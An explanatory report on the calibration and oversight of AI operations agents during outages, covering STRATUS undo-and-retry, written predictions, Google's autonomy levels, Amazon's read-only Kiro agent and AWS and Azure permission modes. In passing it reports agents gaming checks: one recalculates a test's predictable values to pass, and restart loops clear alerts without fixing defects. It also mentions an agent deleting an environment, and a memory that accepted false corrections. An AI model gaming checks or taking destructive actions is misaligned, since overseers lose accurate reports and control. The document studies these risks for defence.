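Senja and colleagues also interviewed six engineers about the label. Two found it useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One warned that a high label early in an incident could steer a team in the wrong direction. Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. An operations agent could similarly escalate when its confidence is low, but require more than high confidence before making a change that is hard to reverse.

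### Overconfidence in other tasks

Coding agents offer some of the closest evidence, because they also work through many steps before reaching an answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to review proposed software fixes and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may be better calibrated.

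Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. A statistical correction fitted to past results reduced it to 0.01. But this kind of correction doesn't change which repairs get higher estimates, and the model's discrimination was only 0.58. With a threshold of 75%, the corrected agent would escalate almost everything. It would avoid most bad actions but couldn't pick out the cases where acting was worthwhile. Claude's discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.64 when it looked for bugs first, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure that this helped.

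Retrieved documents can add to the problem, which matters for LM-PACE because it relies on past incidents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave small open models a passage containing the answer to a factual question and two other passages. The models became more confident when the extra passages were irrelevant. Calibration worsened the most when the extra passages supported a wrong answer, although confidence stayed about the same. During an outage, an old incident with the same alert but a different cause could mislead an agent in the same way. Training the models to judge how useful each passage was before answering improved their calibration, and LM-PACE's question about the strength of the evidence has a similar purpose.

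An agent's confidence is even harder to calibrate over a long investigation. Suppose an agent takes five steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and needs all five to be right. The investigation has a 59% chance of success if the errors are independent, but the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90% if they are linked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the result, and reports that errors in real agents' runs were linked. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. A company should therefore check an agent's confidence in its final diagnosis against final outcomes.

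Zong and colleagues tried another approach, promising models points for answering "I don't know". Across three models, this separated right answers from wrong ones better on average than ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the highest. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which got 36% of its answers wrong with the points and 32% with the ranking when both methods answered the same number of questions. When a small Llama model was given permission to say "I don't know" without points, it answered only 0.2% of the questions, and an operations agent that behaved like that would page an engineer for almost every alert.

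### When repeated runs agree

An agent can also diagnose the same outage several times and treat agreement as a sign that it is right. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested how reliable that sign is by running a Llama model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information. The model was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23.

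They then sorted the 94 questions that had enough data for their main analysis. The model was right in at least 80% of its runs on 62 of them. On another 21, it was right in at most 20% of runs but gave the same wrong answer in at least 60%. An agent that trusted its usual answer on all 83 would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Half of the original questions had yes-or-no answers, so wrong runs could agree more easily than they would on an open-ended diagnosis. But the SREGym system that Su and colleagues tested also repeated its mistakes, failing all five runs on five of its 21 faults.

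Mehta and Datta could use the model's internal state to predict whether runs would follow similar paths, but not whether the answer was right. Telling the model to commit to a strategy didn't improve its accuracy.

Different models can share a mistake too. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models predicted whether the coding agents would succeed before the agents started work. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking a diagnosis with different methods, including ordinary software, because several agents may start from the same false assumption.

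Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If three runs give three different causes, such as the database, the network and a new release, at least two of the diagnoses are wrong or incomplete. An agent can reasonably gather more evidence or escalate when its runs disagree, but it shouldn't make an irreversible change just because they agree.

### Too few incidents

Most companies have far fewer incidents than Microsoft. Suppose the shop's agent stated 90% confidence in its diagnoses of ten outages and was right about nine. An agent that is right only 75% of the time would get at least nine right about a quarter of the time, so this record isn't enough to show that the agent's accuracy is safely above the shop's threshold. A record of 90 right out of 100 would be convincing, but a team with two serious outages a month would need more than four years to collect it.

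Good calibration on common incidents can also hide poor calibration on rare ones. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in every diagnosis and is right in 82% of routine incidents but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. If one incident in 20 is unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is almost 80%, so it looks well calibrated. LM-PACE's evidence score should help because an unfamiliar incident has few useful precedents, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar incidents separately.

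Zhao and colleagues propose that benchmarks include incidents whose true cause isn't on the agent's list of possibilities, and incidents where the data fit several causes equally well. Escalating would then count as a correct result. They would also give the agent credit for identifying the missing evidence and choosing a safe way to get it.

### Disagreement about the true cause

Before a company can measure calibration, it has to decide which diagnoses were right. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain of events on which an operator could have acted, and note that several conditions may combine to cause one incident. The choice of standard can greatly change the result. They report that in the benchmark OpenRCA 2.0, 76% of answers named the right service, 61.5% also traced a verified path from the fault to the symptoms, and 20.7% identified every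 root cause. An agent that stated 75% confidence would look well calibrated by the first standard and very overconfident by the last. Automatic marking can add more errors if it scores answers by similar wording, a problem Tran and colleagues found.

A company can avoid some of these disputes by calibrating the probability that a fix will work, which the threshold rule needs anyway. This can differ from the probability that the diagnosis is correct because, as Clark and colleagues found, a fix may succeed after a wrong diagnosis. Engineers can usually agree on whether service recovered, even if they disagree about the cause. But a recovery may be a coincidence, as it was at Kegworth, and the company only sees the results of fixes that someone tries. When the agent escalates, it should therefore record the fix it would have chosen, for engineers to judge later whether it would have worked.

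### Systems that change after calibration

The shop's software will change many times in the four years it takes to collect 100 serious outages. Recent incidents alone are too few to measure calibration well, and including older ones may mean measuring the agent on a system that no longer exists. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent's tools can also change while its model name stays the same. They recommend replaying past failures after such updates, and returning the agent to read-only work if the data it receives changes or it starts taking more unsupported actions.

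The archive of past incidents can deteriorate too. If someone records a wrong diagnosis as the cause of an incident, a system like LM-PACE may later retrieve it as support for the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues advise storing a verified outcome and an expiry date with each record.

An agent whose calibration is in doubt can rely more on limits that don't depend on its confidence. Dai, Yan and colleagues built a system that separately checks how far a fix's effects could spread and how hard the fix would be to reverse (*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, 2026). In one test, the system diagnosed a fault in a payment service with 72% confidence. It rejected a restart as too hard to reverse and instead drained the service's connections, which ended the incident in 52 seconds.

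When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct diagnoses with random ones, the rate of failed or harmful fixes rose from 11.2% to 15.1%. Real misdiagnoses would probably do more damage than random ones, because a plausible wrong diagnosis tends to lead to a plausible wrong fix.

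## STRATUS: undoing failed fixes and testing a fix against a prediction

An agent that is unsure of its diagnosis can still try a fix, check the result and reverse the fix if it doesn't work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS around this idea. It is a research system that repairs cloud services without human help, and its main safety rule is that a repair attempt must not leave the service worse than before.

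### How STRATUS tries a fix

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. A detection agent notices the failure, and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Both can only read data. A mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out, and an undo agent reverses repairs that fail. Ordinary code selects which agent runs next.

Each attempt has three steps:

1. The mitigation agent records the state of the service and how severe the failure is.
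2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent reverses them all.

The severity score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken promises to customers about speed or availability, and machines that aren't working. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. The score may rise temporarily during an attempted fix. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a faulty version of a program raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

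The undo agent reverses the changes on a list, starting with the newest. Kubernetes, the software that manages programs on many cloud systems, makes this easier because it stores a description of how the system should look and keeps adjusting the system to match. Restoring the old description therefore restores the old arrangement. STRATUS blocks commands it cannot reverse, and moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them.

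A repair may leave a service no worse but still broken, so STRATUS also checks that the alert has cleared, that test requests succeed and that every component is healthy. In one case, a program was running the wrong file. All the components looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS kept investigating and corrected the file, and all 120 requests in a second test then succeeded. When a repair fails these checks, STRATUS can restore the original state and try another plan, up to nine times.

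### What the guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that between attempts, the severity is never higher than when STRATUS detected the failure, because STRATUS undoes any attempt that raises it. They assume that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undoing an attempt restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands.

The guarantee doesn't apply during an attempt. When the faulty version raises the severity to 30, customers are affected until the undo finishes. The score also omits anything unmonitored, such as orders that a rollback has silently corrupted.

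STRATUS can stop its own agents from making changes at the same time, but engineers and other software may also be changing the service, and an undo could erase their work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every change with the task that made it, so that software can find and reverse only that task's changes, even when they span files, a database and an outside web service.

Exact undo is also hard for agents that must work out the recovery themselves. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs a normal run of each task with a run in which something goes wrong. In the main test, agents completed the normal run in 2,406 pairs but recovered from the fault in only 1,124 of these, or 47%. One difficulty is a lost confirmation, which leaves the agent unsure whether its change took effect. In a small simulation, a script that checked the system's state before retrying avoided a needless repeat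 in all 40 cases. STRATUS's undo agent has an easier job because it follows a list mechanically.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on ITBench and on a similar benchmark called AIOpsLab. They also tested a version that retried without undoing its failed attempts, and one that had only a single attempt. All three used GPT-4o:

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
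|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The best competing agents solved 46.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 9.2% of the ITBench ones.

STRATUS solved two of 13 AIOpsLab problems when it was limited to a single attempt. It solved three when it could retry from the state the last attempt left, and nine when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs pile up and make the system harder to fix. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the test used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models that should need fewer attempts. But Clark and colleagues also credit undo and retry for STRATUS's 78.5% repair rate on SREGym, where it used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

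Undo made no difference on ITBench, largely because STRATUS solved eight of its nine problems there by restarting programs. The software that introduced the faults couldn't recognise a program after a restart, so the fault did not come back. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work against lasting faults, such as wrong settings or broken hardware. Clark and colleagues write that a generic restart loop can "solve" 8 of the 18 problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

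*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two general reasons why software can pass a check and still fail its users. The check may leave out something the users want, or the test conditions may differ from real ones. In one example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data. It made the program six times faster by recalculating the test's predictable values instead of storing them, and the program passed every correctness test. ITBench has both weaknesses, because it mainly checks for alerts and its faults can disappear when a program restarts.

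Restarting may still be a good mitigation, as long as the agent doesn't close the incident and record the cause as fixed.

### Writing down a prediction first

Services improve for many reasons, so an improvement after a fix is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. An agent can get stronger evidence by writing down, before it acts, what should change, where, by how much and by when.

Take the online shop's agent, which is 70% sure that the new release broke the checkout. It could predict that errors will fall after a rollback. Or it could roll back one server and predict that within two minutes, failed payments on that server will drop from 40% to below 1%, while the other servers stay near 40%. Suppose the vague prediction comes true 95% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong, because outages often ease by themselves. Suppose the figures for the specific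 prediction are 85% and 5%. The agent's confidence in its diagnosis should then change as follows:

| Prediction | If it comes true | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.665 / 0.815 = 82% | 0.035 / 0.185 = 19% |
| Specific | 0.595 / 0.610 = 98% | 0.105 / 0.390 = 27% |

The agent would misdiagnose 30 of 100 such outages. The vague prediction would come true in 15 of those 30, and the specific one in only one or two. If an outage returns at a cost of $25,000 whenever the agent closes the incident after a wrong diagnosis, closing costs about $4,600 on average after the vague prediction comes true and about $600 after the specific one does.

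The specific prediction also fails for 10 or 11 of the 70 right diagnoses, compared with three or four for the vague one, so the agent will sometimes undo a good fix.

The agent has to commit to its prediction in advance. Otherwise, it could look through the graphs afterwards and pick one that improved. *EvalRx* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in AI models, chooses its test before judging an explanation and tries repairs only for explanations that pass. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) similarly requires operations agents to record their hypothesis at set points in an incident.

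The agent should also check the result with a different method from the one it used to make the change. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) explains that many defects are invisible to the process that created them. After a rollback, for example, the shop's agent should send a test payment, because the release tool's success message shows only that the tool finished.

### How well agents predict

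The most direct evidence on written predictions comes from coding agents. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent improved the tools, instructions and memory that surround a coding model. With every edit, the agent listed the test tasks it expected the edit to fix and those the edit might break. The system compared the list with the next round of results and reversed edits that had not worked.

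About 34% of the tasks that the agent expected to fix were fixed in the next round, and it had predicted 51% of all the fixes. Both figures are about five times what random guessing would give. The agent was much worse at predicting which tasks would break. Only 12% of the tasks it marked as at risk broke, and it had marked 11% of the tasks that broke, about twice the rate for guessing. Over ten rounds, the coding model's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but the study doesn't show how much of this came from the predictions.

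*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses the same kind of two-part prediction and separately counts the failures the agent expected and those it didn't. An operations agent should also list what its fix might break, but if it is as poor at this as the coding agent, its list will miss most of the damage. A company should therefore keep watching the whole service after a fix, including the parts the agent didn't mention.

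Other researchers have had mixed results from asking agents to predict consequences so that they can choose better actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In the workflows, letting a prediction of harm block an action raised all four models' scores for following safety rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100. But three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task used more than six times as much text. In the household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three.

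The researchers also corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained, so having to reconsider an action may help an agent even when the prediction is wrong. When the agents could choose whether to consult a prediction, those that did usually changed their action, but seldom to a safer one.

Better predictions may not be enough to improve an agent's decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of a game or simulated room where they could test moves before making them. Most models did worse on average with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 models were an exception. The models often didn't use the copy or misread its results. These models are now old, and none of the studies tested agents during an outage.

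A failed prediction is weaker evidence against a diagnosis when the agent predicts badly. Suppose the shop agent's specific predictions come true only 40% of the time when its diagnosis is right, and 5% of the time when it is wrong. A successful prediction then raises its confidence from 70% to 95%, almost as high as before. But a failed one lowers it only to 60%, and an agent that undid its fix after every failed prediction would throw away 42 of every 70 right fixes. A company needs to measure how often its agent's predictions come true before it decides how much weight to give a failed one.

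### Dry runs and trials on one machine

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. STRATUS does a dry run whenever Kubernetes supports one, and the mitigation agent can then run the command, change it or cancel it. A dry run can reveal that a command names a server that doesn't exist, or would change seven servers instead of one.

Simpler checks can also catch many mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested software that examines commands before an agent runs them, without executing anything. The software caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. Checking only the syntax and whether the program existed caught half the errors with no false alarms, so an agent short on time could at least run those two.

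Neither method shows whether a fix will restore the service, because a valid command can still carry out the wrong repair. To test the diagnosis, the agent has to try the fix on a real system, and one machine is often enough.

The shop has 50 servers. If the harm from a wrong rollback grows with the number of servers, trying the $60,000 rollback on one of them risks about $1,200. Suppose the trial takes two minutes and gives the same 85% and 5% results as the specific prediction. If the agent rolls back everywhere after a success and otherwise leaves the outage to the engineer, the average cost is:

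- 0.595 × $7,000 + 0.105 × $25,000 + 0.285 × $26,200 + 0.015 × $85,000 = about $15,500

Escalating at once costs $25,000, and rolling back every server at once costs $29,000.

The other 49 servers show what would have happened without the fix. If all 50 recover together, the rollback probably wasn't the reason. A trial also needs enough traffic. If a server handles 200 payments a minute and 1% of them fail, it has a 13% chance of going a minute without a failure even if the fix did nothing. Over three minutes, the chance drops to 0.2%.

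Some fixes can't be tested this way. If the servers share an overloaded database, repairing one server won't solve its problem, and changing the database affects all of them. A fix that is harmless on one machine may also cause harm when applied to many, as in Microsoft's West US outage, so the agent should extend a successful rollback in stages and check each stage.

### Delayed effects, simultaneous fixes and spontaneous recovery

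A prediction needs a time limit that suits the fault. If a program slowly fills its memory over six hours, a restart will make it look healthy for most of that time. Waiting six hours is impractical, but the agent can predict an earlier sign, such as memory use no longer climbing within ten minutes. Early signs are also easier to predict. The models that Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested were much worse at predicting risks several steps ahead than immediate ones.

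If a backlog is likely to keep errors high after a correct fix, the agent should predict that the queue will start to shrink. *AIR* (2026), a system that responds to agents' mistakes, adds a short delay between an agent's steps to detect harm from one step before the next begins. For metastable failures, SREGym continues monitoring after the repair to distinguish a real recovery from a relapse.

Simultaneous fixes are hard to judge separately, as the Kegworth pilots found when they made two changes within seconds. STRATUS has the same weakness because it measures severity only after a whole series of commands. If one command lowers severity by 5 and another raises it by 2, STRATUS measures a net improvement of 3 and keeps both.

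Combining fixes may help less than the sum of their separate gains. In the study of coding agents by Lin, Liu and colleagues, new memory, tools and control software raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when tested one at a time, or 11.1 in total. The complete system gained only 7.3, partly because it also included new instructions that lowered the score when tested alone. The shop's agent could tell the effects of two fixes apart by rolling back one server, adding memory to a second and doing both on a third. In a severe outage, it may be better to apply both fixes to every server and find out later which one worked, as long as the agent records the cause as unknown.

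Some faults clear up by themselves, as SREGym's added disturbances do, so an agent that restarts a program during one may wrongly conclude that the restart fixed it. The best protection against this error is to leave some servers untouched for comparison. Without such servers, the agent can briefly undo the fix and see whether the fault returns, but only if the fault is mild and the fix is easy to reapply.

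### What to do when the prediction fails

If the service is worse or unchanged after the time limit, the agent should normally undo the fix before trying another. If errors were predicted to fall from 40% to below 1% but stop at 20%, the service may have two independent faults, as some SREGym problems do. The agent then has reason to keep the fix while it looks for the second fault.

The agent should then reopen its list of causes. Suppose that before the rollback it gave the release a 70% chance of being the cause, the payment company 15%, an expired certificate 10% and the database 5%. If the specific prediction fails, and was equally unlikely to come true under each of the other three causes, the probabilities become:

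| Cause | Before the trial | After the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 70% | 27% |
| Payment company | 15% | 37% |
| Certificate | 10% | 24% |
| Database | 5% | 12% |

The payment company is now the most likely cause, but its probability is far below the shop's 75% threshold for a risky fix. The agent should gather more evidence about the company instead of moving straight to the next repair.

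An agent also needs a limit on failed attempts, after which it escalates. STRATUS's nine retries are probably too many for a live service. On AIOpsLab, it solved nine of 13 problems, eight of them within 14 minutes and the ninth in 33. The four it failed to solve took between 22 and 35 minutes. A 15-minute limit would have sent all four failures to a human, along with only one problem that STRATUS later solved. Thirteen problems are too few to set a limit for other companies, but a company can look for a similar cut-off in its own agent's records.

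When the agent escalates, it should give the engineer every prediction and its result. The engineer can then see which causes the failed fixes have made less likely and which changes are still in place.

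## Google and Amazon: two working rules for when an agent must ask

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on benchmarks, where a bad fix harms nobody. Google and Amazon run agents on live services, with different rules for when an agent must ask a human. Google's AI Operator must ask before critical operations and whenever a safety check finds too much risk. Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent with read-only access to the cloud accounts behind the service, so the agent investigates and a human decides what to do.

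### Google's five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a scale from L0 to L4. Software monitors the service at every level, and each step up moves one more job from a human to the agent:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries out the fix | Manages incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Human | Human | Human |
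| L2, partial autonomy | Agent | Human | Agent | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Google wants it to take over routine, predictable problems, such as a local capacity shortage or a task failure that engineers know to be temporary.

The online shop's figures show when it is better to wait for approval. Suppose the engineer needs 10 minutes to wake up, read the agent's proposed rollback and approve or reject it. If the agent is right, the outage lasts 15 minutes and costs $15,000. If the agent is wrong and the engineer notices, the outage lasts the usual 25 minutes and costs $25,000. With a 70% diagnosis, the average cost is 0.7 × $15,000 + 0.3 × $25,000, or $18,000. Approval is therefore always better than leaving the whole outage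 to the engineer, which costs $25,000, and it is better than letting the agent act alone if a wrong rollback would do more than about $23,000 of harm. Both comparisons assume that the engineer catches every mistake.

AI Operator investigates again if an alert persists after a fix. It escalates when it can't identify the root cause or the incident falls outside its safe limits. Engineers can follow its reasoning as it works and redirect it at any step. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how long it waits after each fix or how many fixes it may try.

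The rule about root causes is stricter than Google's advice to its human engineers, which is to restore service before looking for the cause. An agent that followed that advice could drain a failing region without knowing why it was failing. AI Operator would escalate instead, which is slower but prevents the agent from acting on the incidents it understands least.

### How an agent earns promotion

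A new agent starts at L2 or below. It moves to L3 for one well-defined kind of incident at a time, after a sustained and statistically significant record of success on Google's "Golden data", past incidents for which a human has confirmed the correct fix. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's software suggests a description of what the engineer did, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it.

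Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and ordinary code checks the final fix. The fix passes only if it exactly matches the confirmed one, including the program and version, so an agent gets no credit for suggesting a rollback without specifying both.

This test is demanding, but it measures agreement with what engineers did. If an engineer restarted a program and the service happened to recover by itself, an agent that proposes the same restart passes, while one that finds a quicker fix fails.

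Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the success rate an agent needs. The threshold formula suggests that it should depend on the fix. Suppose the shop wants its record to be good enough that an agent performing exactly at the threshold would have less than a 5% chance of matching it. Then the agent needs this many successes in a row:

| Harm of a wrong rollback | Threshold | Successes needed in a row |
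|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 9% | 2 |
| $60,000 | 75% | 11 |
| $500,000 | 96% | 77 |

Google may see 77 similar incidents in a reasonable time, but the shop won't. A small company may therefore never have the evidence to promote an agent for fixes that are hard to reverse, though it can promote one for easily reversed fixes fairly soon.

### Checking each action against current conditions

Even after promotion, AI Operator can make changes only by sending requests to a separate execution service called Actus. Actus turns each request into a definite plan, does a dry run, confirms that an open incident justifies the action and looks for conflicting actions. For a drain, Google's software also verifies that there is enough spare capacity and limits the rate of such changes across the company. These limits also apply to humans.

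If an agent asks to act at L3 but the risk score is high, or production is in an unusual state, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Google's risk assessment accounts for the time of day, releases in progress, other open incidents and how much of the service's error budget is left. An error budget is the amount of failure a team allows its service over a period.

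The threshold for draining a region depends on the time of day. Suppose that on a quiet night a mistaken drain costs $2,000, because the other regions have plenty of room, and a correct one saves $20,000. The threshold is then 9%. At peak, suppose a mistaken drain costs $180,000 because it overloads the other regions. The outage is probably more expensive at peak too, so suppose a correct drain saves $40,000. The threshold is then 180,000 / 220,000, or 82%. An agent that is 70% sure should drain the region by itself at night and ask at peak.

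The drawback is that Actus is likely to require approval when delay does the most harm, because a severe outage is itself an unusual state. Google accepts this, and even gives engineers emergency controls that pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere during a major outage. Those controls make sense if an agent has earned its promotion on routine incidents, because its record is then weak evidence of how it will handle a rare one.

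Google also gives each agent its own identity and grants permissions only as the agent needs them. Agents may not use their developers' standing credentials. In Amazon's December 2025 outage, by contrast, the engineer working with Kiro had broader permissions than usual.

### What Google has measured

Google's published results come from tools that inform people. Incident Hypothesis gives the on-call engineer a single likely cause and suggests how to verify it. In an A/B test, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Investigation Dashboards gathers the relevant graphs, past incidents and instructions on one page. It reduced average mitigation time by about 44% for the incidents it supports. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe how they made the second comparison, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of incident that the dashboards cover.

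A 44% cut would reduce the shop engineer's time from 25 minutes to 14, saving $11,000 per outage without any risk of a wrong automatic fix. Better notes from the agent also strengthen the case for escalating. A correct rollback would then save only $9,000 compared with escalating, so the threshold for the $60,000 rollback would rise from 75% to 60,000 / 69,000, or 87%.

Google hasn't published how often AI Operator's autonomous fixes are wrong, how much harm they do or how much time they save. It shows one incident in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. A language model then criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, which should be enough to estimate its error rate. Until Google releases that figure, outsiders who copy its safety checks can't tell how well they work.

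### Amazon's read-only agent

The Kiro team's agent starts a separate session for every ticket. It has an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that fits the alarm, because a long investigation can otherwise exceed the amount of text a model can handle. The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper ones do much of the searching. According to Somarouthu, every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it.

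When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent queries models from three providers at the same time. If their answers conflict, it gathers more evidence. Somarouthu doesn't report how often the answers conflict or how often the extra evidence resolves the conflict.

After the agent diagnosed the stalled responses that Sunday morning, the engineer needed to type only one sentence to choose between fixing a software bug and escalating to another team.

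The agent had done well on a similar problem a week earlier. An alarm suggested that an entire AI model was short of capacity. The agent checked records of which servers had handled each failed request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. It suspected that the groups had uneven quotas, checked this with its read-only access, and found a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on. Adding capacity everywhere would mostly have helped already healthy servers.

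The team still lets only humans resolve a ticket or change its severity. Keeping ticket closure for humans guards against an agent that stops too early. The agent's administrator requests return an error. It increasingly drafts code fixes and alarm-threshold changes, but a human must review them.

Read-only access still leaves some risk. The agent adds engineers' corrections to every later session, and Somarouthu admits that the software for recording them once accepted whatever text was pending. A false correction could mislead many investigations before anyone noticed, and an engineer who trusted one of the resulting diagnoses could apply the wrong fix.

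The rule also costs the shop money. When a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right, having the agent perform the easily reversed rollback saves an average of $13,400 compared with leaving the outage to the engineer. A read-only agent gives up that saving every time. Waiting for a finished diagnosis before paging anyone would add to the loss. The agent took about 13 and a half minutes to diagnose the stalled responses, and the same delay would cost the shop about $13,600 in sales. Paging the engineer when the investigation starts would avoid most of that.

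Approval can also be difficult in practice because the request has to reach someone. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, makes its incident agent read-only by default when it works autonomously. The company left the approval process out of incident work because it couldn't rely on a request appearing in Slack, its chat software, when the agent needed an answer.

### Permission modes in commercial agents

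Companies that buy an operations agent get a ready-made version of these rules. AWS used to advise customers to give its DevOps Agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, the agent became able to make changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of the new feature and quotes its documentation.

An operator has to approve every change. AWS's standard set of permissions for these changes, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, excludes little besides identity, credential and account management. But the policy only sets an upper limit. For each approved change, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation alone, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. The agent refuses to delete databases, servers and other resources even if the customer's policy allows it and the operator approves. Kiro could not have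 deleted the environment in December 2025 if it had worked under the same restriction.

In Takayama's first test, the agent found that someone had removed a network rule that let an application reach its database. It planned to restore the rule, but that operation wasn't on AWS's list, so the agent couldn't do it. In the second test, the agent planned to restore a missing network route. Takayama pressed the approval button, and the application recovered. The first test shows the drawback of a fixed list, because a human had to carry out a fix the agent had already worked out.

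A company can also bypass such limits by connecting two agents. AWS describes an automated process that sends DevOps Agent's mitigation plan to Kiro, which runs without anyone present and can write files and run commands. DevOps Agent's approval button offers no protection there, so someone has to review Kiro's output before it reaches production or restrict what Kiro can access.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent leaves more to the customer. In Review mode, it proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. A third mode is read-only. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents on test systems and for routine health checks. The mode and the agent's permissions must both allow an action. The permissions matter more here than at AWS because, according to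 Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that people consistently approve. That may be long enough for an alert that fires every day. A shop with two serious outages a month would see only one or two in that time, far fewer than the 11 successes it needs for the $60,000 rollback. Approvals also show only that engineers agreed with a fix, so the shop should count how many approved fixes worked.

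On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, an alternative to constant approval that turns a company's rules for an agent into formal logic and proves mathematically that the agent can't break them. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, explains that developers have until now tested agents on one scenario after another, which can't cover every case. Such a proof could guarantee that an agent never deletes a production database, but not that it has diagnosed an outage correctly. An agent can also do a lot of harm within its rules. Knight Capital's rollback, for example, broke no rule about who could remove software.

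### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want to go much further than Google or Amazon. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer every alert and page a human only for really new problems, with the evidence already prepared. Tane founded a company built on this idea and so has a commercial interest in it, but the argument deserves attention. Teams set their alarms to ignore small irregularities because engineers' time is scarce. If an agent can investigate without taking up much of that time, a team can look into a response time that has slowly risen by 3%, and may find a fault before customers do.

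However, cheap investigations don't make automatic repairs safe. Suppose the shop's agent investigates 1,000 small irregularities a month, and 10 of them are real faults. If it recognises nine of the 10 but also mistakes 2% of the harmless irregularities for faults, it will report about 29 faults, of which only nine, or 31%, are real. That is enough to justify a fix that is trivial to undo, but not the $60,000 rollback. Tane suggests ending most investigations with a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. The engineer would see about 20 unnecessary proposals a month, and might start approving them without much thought.

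Tane's plan also requires the agent to recognise when a problem is new. On SREGym, agents blamed an unfamiliar disk fault on more familiar problems, such as heavy traffic. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to page anybody.

In a response to Tane on Surfing Complexity, Hochstein treats an operations agent as a control system, like an autopilot. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, which is why a language model might succeed where simpler automation fails. But a complex controller is also harder for people to predict, and Hochstein notes that unexpected behaviour by control systems contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Better models may not solve this, because an agent can become more capable without becoming more like a human colleague. Hochstein argues by analogy and gives no count of such failures among operations agents. Google's emergency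 controls would at least let engineers stop the agents before trying to understand what they had done.

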